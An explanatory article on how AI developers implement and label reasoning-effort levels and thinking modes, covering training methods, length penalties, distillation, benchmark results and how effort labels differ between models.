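# Reasoning-effort settings and thinking modes: when one AI model is presented as several

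## Background: models, weights and thinking time

Reasoning-effort settings and thinking modes control how much computation an AI model uses to answer. A user who raises the setting usually waits longer and pays more, but usually gets a better result on hard problems. Developers often give a setting its own name, which then appears in menus and score tables beside the names of separately trained models. In early 2025, for example, paying ChatGPT users could choose between "o3-mini" and "o3-mini-high", which appear to have been one model at two settings.

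### One arithmetic problem, two ways

A large language model calculates its output using weights, numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model runs all the text so far through its weights to produce one more token. The software adds that token to the text, and the calculation starts again. For a text of a given length, each pass takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether the next token is trivial or very hard to get right.

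Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 36 pencils and hands out 125 pencils. How many remain? A model that answers directly has to do all the multiplying and subtracting within the one or two passes that produce "379". A model that works step by step first writes that 10 boxes hold 360 pencils, that 4 more hold 144, that the total is 504, and that 504 minus 125 is 379. This takes perhaps fifty tokens, and therefore fifty passes, each of which can use the intermediate results already written down. Both models have the same weights but use different amounts of inference-time compute, which is the computation that goes into using a model as opposed to training it.

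Even before anyone sold a "thinking" model, the same weights could score very differently depending on whether the model wrote out its steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make sufficiently large off-the-shelf models do this, with no retraining. The technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Later work in 2022 got significant gains on many problems just by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

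Current models produce such steps without being asked. The steps are called reasoning tokens, and a model generates them to work on a problem before or between the parts of its visible answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains in its developer guide that an answer may involve a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Developers cannot read these tokens but pay for them at the rate for output. The tokens also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at one time. If a request hits its token limit during the reasoning, the developer pays but receives no visible answer. OpenAI suggests that newcomers set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

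Models also use thinking tokens on easy problems. In a worked example in Google's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, solving the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 takes 1,525 tokens, including 886 thinking tokens. Another version of the example lists 908 thinking tokens out of 1,364.

### The model, the identifier and the menu label

People may use any of three kinds of name to say which model wrote an answer. The first is the name of the trained model, which is a particular set of weights. The second is the model identifier, the string that a developer's software includes in a request to the programming interface (API). The third is the label shown in the product's menu.

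In the API, the model and the setting are usually separate fields. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists one identifier, `gpt-6-astra`, and five effort levels. Requests to Anthropic's Claude models also name the model, such as `claude-opus-5-5`, separately from the effort level. Model names can still mislead. OpenAI directs the identifier `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`. For a while in December 2024, the name "o1" covered two sets of weights, because OpenAI gave developers a version with new post-training (further training after the main run) while ChatGPT still served the version from two weeks earlier.

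Menu labels are even less closely tied to the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu in which a user selects "GPT-6" and then a thinking level. GPT-6 Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High. At Pro, the user gets GPT-6 Astra, which has its own identifier, and OpenAI does not disclose on the help page whether the two share any weights. A user who moves from Extra High to Pro therefore switches models on what looks like a single scale. The label does not include the word "Sol", as OpenAI explains in the page's list of frequent questions. OpenAI also tells business customers that the model under "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive.

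Some menus combine model and effort in a single preset. In October 2026, OpenAI warned that the default presets in ChatGPT Work would include GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium for some users, where others had GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. The Claude menu is easier to follow. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* treats the three as separate choices, although several recent models no longer have a thinking switch.

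### A short history

Reasoning first reached the public as a separate product. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview, which users could select instead of the general-purpose GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained it to make better use of a chain of thought through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o1 as applying step-by-step prompting in training as well as in use.

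The same model can get different scores depending on how it is used, as OpenAI's results for o1 show. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts. The model changed only between the first two results. The later gains came from more computation at the time of use and, for the 93% figure, the scoring function.

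In December 2024, OpenAI added an explicit `reasoning_effort` setting for o1 to its API. Ordinary users saw little of this until 31 January 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model with low, medium and high effort. Developers could pick any of the three, but in ChatGPT two of them appeared as separate models. "o3-mini" ran at medium effort, and paying users could also choose "o3-mini-high", which OpenAI described as a "higher-intelligence version" that took a little longer. The menu had no entry for low effort.

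The launch post strongly implies that o3-mini-high had the same weights as o3-mini, though it never states this. It presents high effort as an option of o3-mini and labels the top bars in its charts "o3-mini (high)". Three months later OpenAI (2025) replaced the entry with "o4-mini-high" and called such entries "variants", comparing them to a high effort setting.

The separate entry was defensible because, on competition maths, changing the effort setting affected scores as much as changing the model. On the AIME, o3-mini at low effort did about as well as the older and smaller o1-mini. At medium effort it matched o1, and at high effort it beat both, with 83.6%. The pattern was weaker on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where o3-mini needed high effort to match o1.

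Anthropic took a different approach on 24 February 2025, when its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market", a model that could either answer at once or think at length first. The company argued that reasoning should be part of a general model, just as people use a single brain for quick replies and deep reflection. The analogy reflects a design preference more than evidence, and "first" is Anthropic's own claim. But the new model could answer without reasoning, whereas o1 and o3-mini had adjustable effort but no way to switch reasoning off. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers who use OpenAI's models, dates the value `none` to GPT-5.1.

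Developers could also set a thinking budget for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a cap of up to 128,000 tokens. Output tokens, including thinking tokens, cost $15 per million in both modes. At that rate, a direct answer of 500 tokens cost less than a cent, while a response from the same model that used all 128,000 tokens cost $1.92, more than 250 times as much.

Since then the large developers have mostly moved from numerical budgets to named levels. Google switched with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls the levels relative guidelines, not guarantees about tokens. OpenAI added `none` at the bottom of its list and `xhigh`, then `max`, at the top. Anthropic now has five levels, which its documentation page *Effort* describes as a way to trade thoroughness against token use "with a single model".

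By late 2026 a developer could choose among these:

| Model | Effort levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | 3 |

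OpenAI and Anthropic normally offer five or six effort levels, but Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon went on general release in October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), does not. The option to skip thinking, which was the selling point of hybrid models in 2025, has become less common among the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The effort level is the main control developers still have over these models.

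### Three models or eighteen?

The GPT-5.6 family has three members, Sol, Terra and Luna, and each can be run at six effort levels, so it could be counted as three models or as eighteen.

Counting by training gives three models, since changing the effort field does not change the weights. Even three is partly a count of names, because OpenAI's guide distinguishes the models by capability and cost, not by what is inside them. The argument for counting eighteen is that behaviour changes with effort. If o3-mini performs like one older model at low effort and like a better one at medium, a user who knows only the name "o3-mini" does not know what to expect. But Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at `xhigh`, so new weights can matter more than the effort setting. Which matters more seems to depend on the models and the task.

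A score for o3-mini on the AIME means little without the effort level, and a ranking that compares one company's model at `max` with another's at `medium` may reflect the settings more than the models. Testing every setting avoids this problem, but if three models have six settings each, it takes eighteen sets of runs instead of three, and the high-effort runs cost the most.

Effort settings matter to buyers partly because they affect cost. Higher effort uses up a Claude subscriber's limits faster, and a small model at high effort can compete with a larger one at lower effort. Anthropic advises customers who run Claude Haiku 5.5 at `xhigh` or `max` to compare it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on performance, cost and speed. Buyers also need to know which model and setting they are using, because both can change. On the $200 ChatGPT plan, a subscriber who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves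 automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium.

Regulators face the same problem of counting models, with more at stake. If they require safety tests for each new model, they must decide whether adding a `max` setting to existing weights creates one. Treating every such change as a new model would make developers repeat the tests for even small adjustments to the settings. But if new settings never counted, a developer could test a model at medium effort and then sell it at a level where it can do considerably more, without anyone having checked the added capabilities.

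## How one set of weights learns several effort levels

Several developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have published how their effort settings work. In these models, changing the effort level changes either the text the model receives or the point at which the serving software ends the reasoning, while the weights stay the same. Both methods depend on earlier training that prepared the weights to respond to them.

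### From the setting to the model

The simplest way to control effort is with a line of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with low, medium and high effort levels. A developer selects a level by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message, the instructions that come before the user's request. The model processes these tokens like any others, and they influence the probability of every later token, including the one that ends the reasoning. At low effort, the model therefore usually stops thinking sooner.

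Changing that one word raised the larger gpt-oss model's score on the 2025 AIME, without tools, from 50% at low effort to 80% at medium and 92.5% at high. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score rose only from 86% at low effort to 90% at high. OpenAI reports roughly log-linear returns on most tasks, so each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of tokens rather than adding a fixed amount.

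Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has an on/off switch for thinking in its chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model reads. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning in a block between an opening and a closing marker, then writes the answer. If a developer sets `enable_thinking=False`, the template writes both markers at the start of the model's turn, with nothing between them. The model receives a text in which the thinking is already over, so it continues with the answer. Users can also type a no-thinking flag into their message, and the model then writes the empty block itself. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls the flag a "soft" switch and the pre-filled block a "hard" one.

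The markers let the software find the reasoning and hide it from the user. They do not make a model reason, and Raschka expects that a model trained without them would reach similar scores. Other developers use variations of the same trick. The template of GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, turns thinking off by writing only the closing marker. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an empty block to turn reasoning off. To select medium effort, its template adds a short request for efficient reasoning to the user's latest message.

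A thinking budget works differently because the serving software enforces it. In the procedure that *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes, the software counts the reasoning tokens as the model produces them. Once the count reaches the budget, the software looks for the next line break and inserts the closing marker there. If no line break comes within 500 tokens, it closes the block anyway. The model then continues from the altered text and writes its answer using whatever reasoning it has completed. Qwen3's version also inserts an instruction to stop thinking.

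Such a budget can only shorten the reasoning. If a model would have stopped after 800 tokens, a budget of 10,000 changes nothing. An effort label can shorten or lengthen the reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee a particular length. In Nemotron 3 Ultra the two controls are independent, so a developer can combine regular or medium effort with a tight or loose budget.

Cutting off the reasoning can sometimes improve results. In tests for *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA gave the model a total of 16,384 tokens per answer, first with no separate limit on reasoning and then with a reasoning budget of about 13,000. The budget raised the score on the visual mathematics test MathVista-Mini from 80.3 to 82.8, and on the video test VideoMME from 67.5 to 70.3. NVIDIA suggests that the budget ended some reasoning that had fallen into repetitive loops. It may also have helped by leaving room for an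 answer.

### Why the same label does little on an untrained model

Anyone can type "Reasoning: low" into the system message of any language model. A model that never saw the phrase in training may still become a little briefer, because it has learned what the words mean. But its developer has not trained it to link the phrase to a particular length, or to stay accurate when it reasons briefly.

DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from 2026, has a public instruction for its highest effort level. It begins: "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." It also requires the model to test its logic against edge cases and write out every rejected hypothesis. DeepSeek trained this mode with more room for reasoning and a weaker penalty on length. Raschka concludes that the instruction selects a behaviour created in training, and that a user who pasted it into an arbitrary model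 would not get the same response.

Prompts have some effect even without special training. In 2022, "Let's think step by step" got models to write out steps, but only ones they were already able to write. It did not give developers several effort levels, each with a fairly predictable cost and accuracy.

Budgets can also fail when a model hasn't been trained to have its reasoning cut short. When NVIDIA first tested its budget control on Nemotron Nano 2, the model often made up for the lost reasoning by continuing to work through the problem in its visible answer, which used up many of the tokens the limit was meant to save. The effect disappeared after NVIDIA added examples of cut-off reasoning to the training data, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*.

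Qwen3 is a partial exception because it can answer from unfinished reasoning even though its developers did not explicitly train it to. The ability emerged after they had taught the model to answer both with and without thinking. So a control does not always need its own training examples, although Qwen3's training had already covered something similar.

### Learning from mixed examples

The most direct way to teach effort levels is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example requests and responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. If the responses after one effort label contain long reasoning and those after another contain none, the model learns to predict from the label which kind of response follows.

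Qwen3's developers did this in a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion. According to Raschka, they first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions, then improved its reasoning with reinforcement learning. After that, they fine-tuned it on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. The direct examples carried the no-thinking flag and had an empty thinking block followed by a short answer. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model follow instructions and formats more reliably.

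The lower levels may need only a small share of the training data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with regular, low-effort and reasoning-off modes. Low-effort examples made up 2% of more than seven million fine-tuning samples, or at least 140,000. NVIDIA generated them with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to low effort. For the reasoning-off mode, it removed the reasoning from a random 3% of samples.

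NVIDIA then prepared the model for budgets in a short extra stage of 350 training steps. It collected the model's own responses and cut 12% of the reasoning traces at random points. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept the original final answer after each cut and excluded the inserted closing marker from the training signal. Excluding the marker kept the model from learning to stop thinking at random points, while it still learned to answer after its reasoning was cut off.

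For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA switched to generating its medium-effort examples with Kimi K3 at low effort, so one developer's low-effort output can serve as training data for another's medium setting.

### Putting a price on tokens

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate responses of a certain length, but it does not directly teach the model which reasoning it can safely leave out. Developers teach this with reinforcement learning, which makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. To teach effort levels, they put the level in the prompt and subtract a length penalty from each attempt's score. The level determines how fast the penalty grows with length.

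A simplified reward for a single attempt is:

R = correct − λ(e) × tokens

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, e is the effort level, and λ(e) is the price of one token at that level. Suppose the model can approach a problem in two ways. A 1,000-token answer is right 60% of the time, and an 8,000-token answer is right 80% of the time. The average rewards are:

| Effort | Price per token, λ | 1,000 tokens, 60% right | 8,000 tokens, 80% right |
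|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.00005 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| High | 0.00001 | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 |

The short answer earns a higher reward than the long one under the low-effort setting's per-token penalty, while the long answer earns more under the smaller high-effort penalty. The rewards are equal at a penalty of about 0.000029 per token, where the deduction for the long answer's extra 7,000 tokens cancels out its 20-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Training therefore makes short attempts more common after the low-effort label and long attempts more common after the high-effort label.

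The label has to be in the prompt for this to work. If the developer alternated between the two penalties without telling the model which one applied, the average penalty would be 0.00003. The two approaches would then score almost the same, 0.57 and 0.56, and training would produce a single compromise effort level instead of two.

The formula also helps explain why high effort doesn't always produce a long answer. On an easy problem, 1,000 tokens might give a 98% chance of success and 8,000 tokens 99%. Even with the high-effort token penalty, the short answer scores higher, at 0.97 versus 0.91. A model trained this way learns how much an additional token must improve the chance of success at each effort level, and the number of tokens it uses still depends on the problem.

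Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, comes closest to this formula. Its effort setting is a continuous value between 0 and 1. For example, a system message might ask for a thinking effort of 0.8. During reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts, the developer varied the penalty per token according to the requested effort. Raschka notes that it did not disclose the exact reward or the penalty values. The formula above is a simplification of what it may have used.

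A constant penalty per token teaches a model to abandon hard problems if the penalty is too high. With the low-effort penalty, a correct solution of 30,000 tokens earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is less than the model would get for giving up at once.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tried to avoid this in Kimi K2.5 with a method called Toggle. Training alternates between a phase that rewards staying within a token budget and a phase that restores the usual maximum length. Each problem has its own budget, based on the lengths of the model's correct answers to it, and the budget applies only once the model solves that problem often enough. According to Raschka, Toggle cut token use by 25 to 30% in a test on an earlier Kimi model, with little change in scores. Toggle reduces the tokens used in one mode but does not create a setting for users.

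For Kimi K3, Moonshot penalized answers that exceeded a token budget. On simple problems that a program can check, a correct answer within the budget scores 1, a wrong one within it scores 0, and any answer over the budget scores −1. A correct answer over the budget therefore scores lower than a wrong one within it. This rule is much harsher than a per-token penalty and probably gives the developer firmer control over length.

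The effect of such training seems to extend beyond the kinds of problem used for it. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, about 4% of the reinforcement-learning prompts were in medium-effort mode, and these covered only mathematics, science and coding, but NVIDIA reports that the mode also used fewer tokens on other kinds of task. On average across the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, medium effort used about 2.2 times fewer tokens than regular effort, and its accuracy was roughly 9% lower.

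### Combining several specialists

A developer can also train a separate model for each effort level and then combine them into a single model, the only one users receive. The usual technique is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of others, its teachers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialists under different reinforcement-learning settings, with a length penalty and context window specific to each mode. Think Max had the longest context window and a smaller length penalty than Think High. DeepSeek also trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilled more than ten teachers into one student model. The report does not explain how the effort specialists relate to the subject specialists, so readers cannot tell what each teacher contributed.

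In DeepSeek's on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem. At each point in the attempt, the software compares the student's probabilities for the next token with a teacher's, and training moves the student towards the teacher. The quantity to minimise is:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ × D(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher number i, and wᵢ is the importance DeepSeek assigns to that teacher. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the student and the teacher assign the same probabilities.

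Suppose a student model has just found a result, and there is a 40% chance that its next token will begin a check of the work. A low-effort teacher might put that chance at 5% and a max-effort teacher at 60% (these numbers are invented). Training pushes the student's 40% down when the prompt asks for low effort and the low-effort teacher supervises, and up when the prompt asks for max effort and the max-effort teacher supervises. The teachers need not cancel each other out, because the effort instruction is part of the text, so a single set of weights can give different probabilities for different instructions.

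The advantage over a reward for correctness is that the student gets feedback on every token instead of only at the end of the attempt. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens because it found that estimates based on one token at a time, which take less compute, often made training unstable.

Moonshot applied the method more systematically to Kimi K3. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning at multiple effort levels across general, agentic and coding domains. Raschka explains that for general tasks, general agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and coding agents, Moonshot first trained a max-effort specialist with a generous token budget, then lowered the budget to obtain high-effort and low-effort versions. It then distilled the nine specialists into one model. The software selects an effort level by adding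 a plain-language instruction about thinking effort to the prompt.

The approach also appears in academic work. *ORBIT* (2026) trains policies under different length limits and distils them into a single model, where different prompts select different modes. The paper reports high accuracy in each mode and clear separation between them.

Combining specialists can fail if they are too different. When NVIDIA used distillation for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with teachers for subjects such as software engineering and web search, it found that teachers with substantially different training histories did not combine well with the student. NVIDIA hypothesizes that the student's attempts were so unfamiliar to these teachers that their feedback became unreliable. Brief fine-tuning on the teachers' kind of data before distillation reduced the problem. Moonshot's effort specialists may be easier to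 combine, since it derived the lower levels by tightening the budget of the max-effort version, but Kimi K3 is not a direct test of this.

DeepSeek's results show how different the modes of one distilled model can be:

| Test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
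| SimpleQA-Verified (factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE Verified (software repairs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |

On HMMT, nearly all the gain comes from turning thinking on, while on Apex the step from High to Max also matters. But DeepSeek did not isolate the effect of the learned mode, because it changed other settings too. On the knowledge and reasoning tests, including the first three in the table, it gave the three modes context windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens, in order of increasing effort. On mathematics, it also gave Think Max a different prompt, which asked for a rigorous proof of the answer.

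Context length also matters outside the laboratory. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM serving software, specifies a context of at least 384K tokens for Think Max so that the model's output isn't cut off. On a server with a smaller limit, a user who selects Max gets the correct instruction and weights but may not get the full performance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed

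OpenAI has published much less about its methods. The gpt-oss model card has three sentences on effort training, which state that OpenAI trained the models for three levels, that a keyword in the system message selects the level, and that higher levels produce longer reasoning on average. Elsewhere the card mentions reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those for o3. It does not specify which examples OpenAI used, how it rewarded or penalised length, or whether it trained separate specialists first.

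For GPT-5.6, even how the model receives the effort setting is uncertain. Raschka presumes that the ChatGPT menu changes a line in the system message, as in gpt-oss, and suspects that OpenAI combined fine-tuning with a reward that depends on length. These guesses are reasonable, but gpt-oss is weak evidence about products that OpenAI released a year later.

The phrase "with a single model" in Anthropic's documentation implies shared weights, but the documentation does not explain how the company trained Claude to respond to the five levels. Anthropic has not disclosed the training examples or any length penalty, and it has not said whether the model receives the level as text or whether the company distilled specialist models. Readers can't infer the training method from the level names, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic all use "max" and at least the first two used different methods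 to train it.

### Thinking that leaks into the direct mode

If one set of weights learns both to think and to answer directly, the two behaviours may affect each other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that only answers directly. They ran both models on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH500, and a science test, GPQA. They measured the accuracy and length of the responses and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often signal that a model is reconsidering.

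The switch worked. On the AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 63% with thinking on, using an average of 11,395 tokens, and 24% with thinking off, using 4,062. But the older model used only 1,729 tokens and scored 7%. On MATH500, the reconsidering words appeared 83,703 times in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, 646 times in its direct answers, and never in the older model's answers. In one example, Qwen3-8B left the thinking block empty as required, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself in the visible answer.

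Another language model, acting as judge, classified 92 to 100% of the direct answers from three Qwen3 models as containing "implicit reasoning". That figure probably overstates the leak, because the category included any step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer. In the paper's example, the prompt itself asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a model that shows its working is following instructions.

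Another weakness of comparing Qwen3 with Qwen2.5 is that they differ in much more than hybrid training. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they fine-tuned three copies of a single base model on 80,000 mathematics examples each. One copy was trained only on thinking examples, one only on direct examples, and the hybrid on a five-to-four mixture of the two.

With thinking on, the hybrid scored 86.1% on MATH500, almost matching the pure thinking model's 86.7%. With thinking off, some of the thinking behavior leaked into its answers. They averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the pure direct model, and contained 64,622 words that signal reconsidering, while the direct model's answers contained none. The leak was useful if only accuracy mattered, since the hybrid got 77% of the problems right in direct mode and the pure direct model got 53%. There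 was hardly any leak on the AIME, where the hybrid's direct answers averaged 854 tokens and contained only one such word in total.

So the amount of leakage can vary widely between tests, even for the same weights. A "no thinking" score may therefore include some reasoning that the model did in its visible answer. The number of output tokens is a better guide to how much work the model did than whether thinking was switched on.

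Wang and colleagues also looked for training choices that separate the modes more cleanly, and found that more data helped. When they increased the training set from 20,000 to 140,000 examples, direct answers on MATH500 shrank to 776 tokens, not far above the 609 the model used before the training. Answers also became shorter when the thinking and direct examples came from different questions, and when the share of direct examples rose moderately.

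The order of training made a large difference. With 20,000 examples, a model that learned to think first and then trained on the mixture used 870 tokens for a direct answer on MATH500, while a model trained on everything shuffled together used 2,214. The researchers suggest that long thinking examples dominate the training signal when a model has to learn how and when to reason at the same time, but they have not tested this directly. Qwen3's developers had already used the order that worked best.

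A recipe based on these findings reduced the average direct answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the count of reconsidering words from 5,917 to 522, while maintaining accuracy in both modes. The training experiments used only fine-tuning, on fairly small models. Developers that add reinforcement learning with a penalty for length may separate the modes more cleanly, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial models.

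### Letting the model choose

With all the controls described so far, a person or a program outside the model chooses the mode. Under adaptive thinking, the model decides whether and how long to think about each request. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with other ways of automating the choice. It sorts the available controls into on/off switches (e.g. Qwen3.5), effort levels (e.g. gpt-oss) and numerical budgets (e.g. ByteDance's Seed-OSS). Seed-OSS can track its budget as it reasons by noting how many tokens it has used and how many remain.

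The benchmark covers three strategies for switching between modes. In the first, which is closest to adaptive thinking, a prompt instructs the model to judge the problem's difficulty and adjust its reasoning. Under routing, a separate step classifies the problem before the model starts to answer. Under the speculative strategy, the model starts in a fast mode and switches to thinking if it shows signs of uncertainty, such as the word "wait" or a next token that is hard to predict. The researchers tested each strategy without extra training, with fine-tuning, and with each of two forms of reinforcement learning, for a total of twelve configurations. They used six models, with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, and five problem sets in mathematics, science and programming.

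Without extra training, the results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five sets, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never think | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Prompt the model to choose | 47.6% | 12,400 |
| Route by difficulty | 44.1% | 14,300 |
| Start fast, switch if uncertain | 45.8% | 21,200 |

Never thinking beat always thinking because of the programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, one of the two programming sets, the model scored 36% without thinking and 22% with it. On the 2025 AIME, however, thinking raised its score from 53% to 70%. A method that chooses between the modes can therefore do better than either mode alone, and all three methods did so for this model.

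Ning and colleagues' results for other models do not support their description of the prompt-based strategy as a consistent "win-win", with higher accuracy and fewer tokens. For gpt-oss-20B, the prompt cut the average answer from 19,700 tokens to 4,000 but also lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 32.9%. Seed-OSS's accuracy fell by about five percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, used more tokens with the prompt than when it always thought. On the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, the prompt raised accuracy by about seven points over constant thinking, though DeepSeek-V3.1 used slightly more tokens. Choosing a mode well seems to require judging how hard a problem is, which the smallest models may not be able to do reliably.

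One form of reinforcement learning cut token use by 65% under routing, 31% under prompting and 23% under the speculative strategy, compared with the untrained version. Accuracy changed by no more than one or two percentage points, so the model had mainly learned when it could skip the reasoning. These training experiments used only Qwen3.5-9B and only mathematics problems as training data.

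## What an effort label means and how defaults change

An effort label ranks a setting against the other settings of the same model. "High" makes the model do more work than "medium" does, using the same weights, but it does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens, seconds or dollars. On another model, "high" may involve far more or far less work. Models also differ in which levels they accept and which level is the default when a request doesn't name one. Developers sometimes change the default in a product that people already use.

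### What the setting controls

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) says that the effort setting appears in the prompt before the developer's content. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) adds that Claude learned during training how to behave at each level. Claude therefore seems to receive its effort level as part of its input, much as gpt-oss does, although neither post gives the wording Claude receives.

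The effort setting affects Claude's visible text and tool calls as well as its thinking, so it makes a difference even when thinking is off. Tool calls are the structured requests a model uses to read a file, run a test or search the web. At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer calls, combine several operations into one, and start work without explaining its plan. At high effort, it reads more files and checks more of its work before returning to the user. In an example Hallie gives, the high-effort run takes roughly seven times as many tokens as a lower-effort run on the same prompt.

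Anthropic warns that changing the effort level does not reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's replies and barely affects the length of Claude Fable 5.2's. Developers who want shorter replies from these models have to ask for them in the prompt.

OpenAI defines its effort parameter more narrowly, as guidance on how much the model should think, and GPT-5 introduced a separate setting for the length of visible text. In practice the two companies' settings overlap. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide that also covers older models, suggests lowering effort to make GPT-5 explore less and make fewer unnecessary tool calls. A high effort level doesn't guarantee any thinking. *Reasoning*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that GPT-5.6 models treat effort as a ceiling and may produce no reasoning tokens for a prompt they judge to be easy.

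A numerical thinking budget sets a maximum on thinking, but Anthropic has removed this control from its recent models. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that a request with a budget now returns an error and that there is no fixed mapping from budgets to effort levels. It recommends testing two or three levels instead. A developer who replaces a 10,000-token budget with "high" gives up a known limit on thinking. The remaining hard limit, `max_tokens`, covers thinking and the reply together, and cuts the response off when it is reached.

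### The same word on different models

Anthropic chooses its effort levels by picking points on the curve between computation and quality that give users a good range of options, according to its April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The levels are therefore product decisions, which Anthropic can make differently for each model.

Anthropic has recalibrated the effort levels between versions of its mid-sized Sonnet models. According to its *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, Sonnet 5 at medium is about as intelligent as Sonnet 4.6 at high, and Sonnet 5 at high is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at max. Anthropic recalibrated the levels again with Sonnet 5.5, so each produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Sonnet 5. The migration guide doesn't give the direction or size of the change.

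The increase in cost between effort levels also varies. Martin reports that on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of 50 very hard programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 cost $5.35 per task at low effort and $19.00 at max, about 3.6 times as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the cost of Claude Fable 5.1 went from about $0.30 per question to $2.23, more than seven times as much. Because both the models and the tasks differ, these comparisons don't show why the increases differ, but they do show that effort labels have no fixed relationship to cost.

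Anthropic advises people who benchmark Sonnet 5 to match models by how long they think, not by the name of the effort level. This is better than matching labels, but thinking length is measured in tokens, which also differ between models. Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text, so the same reasoning that took 10,000 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 would take about 13,000 on Sonnet 5. A tester who gave both models 10,000 tokens would therefore leave Sonnet 5 with less room to reason.

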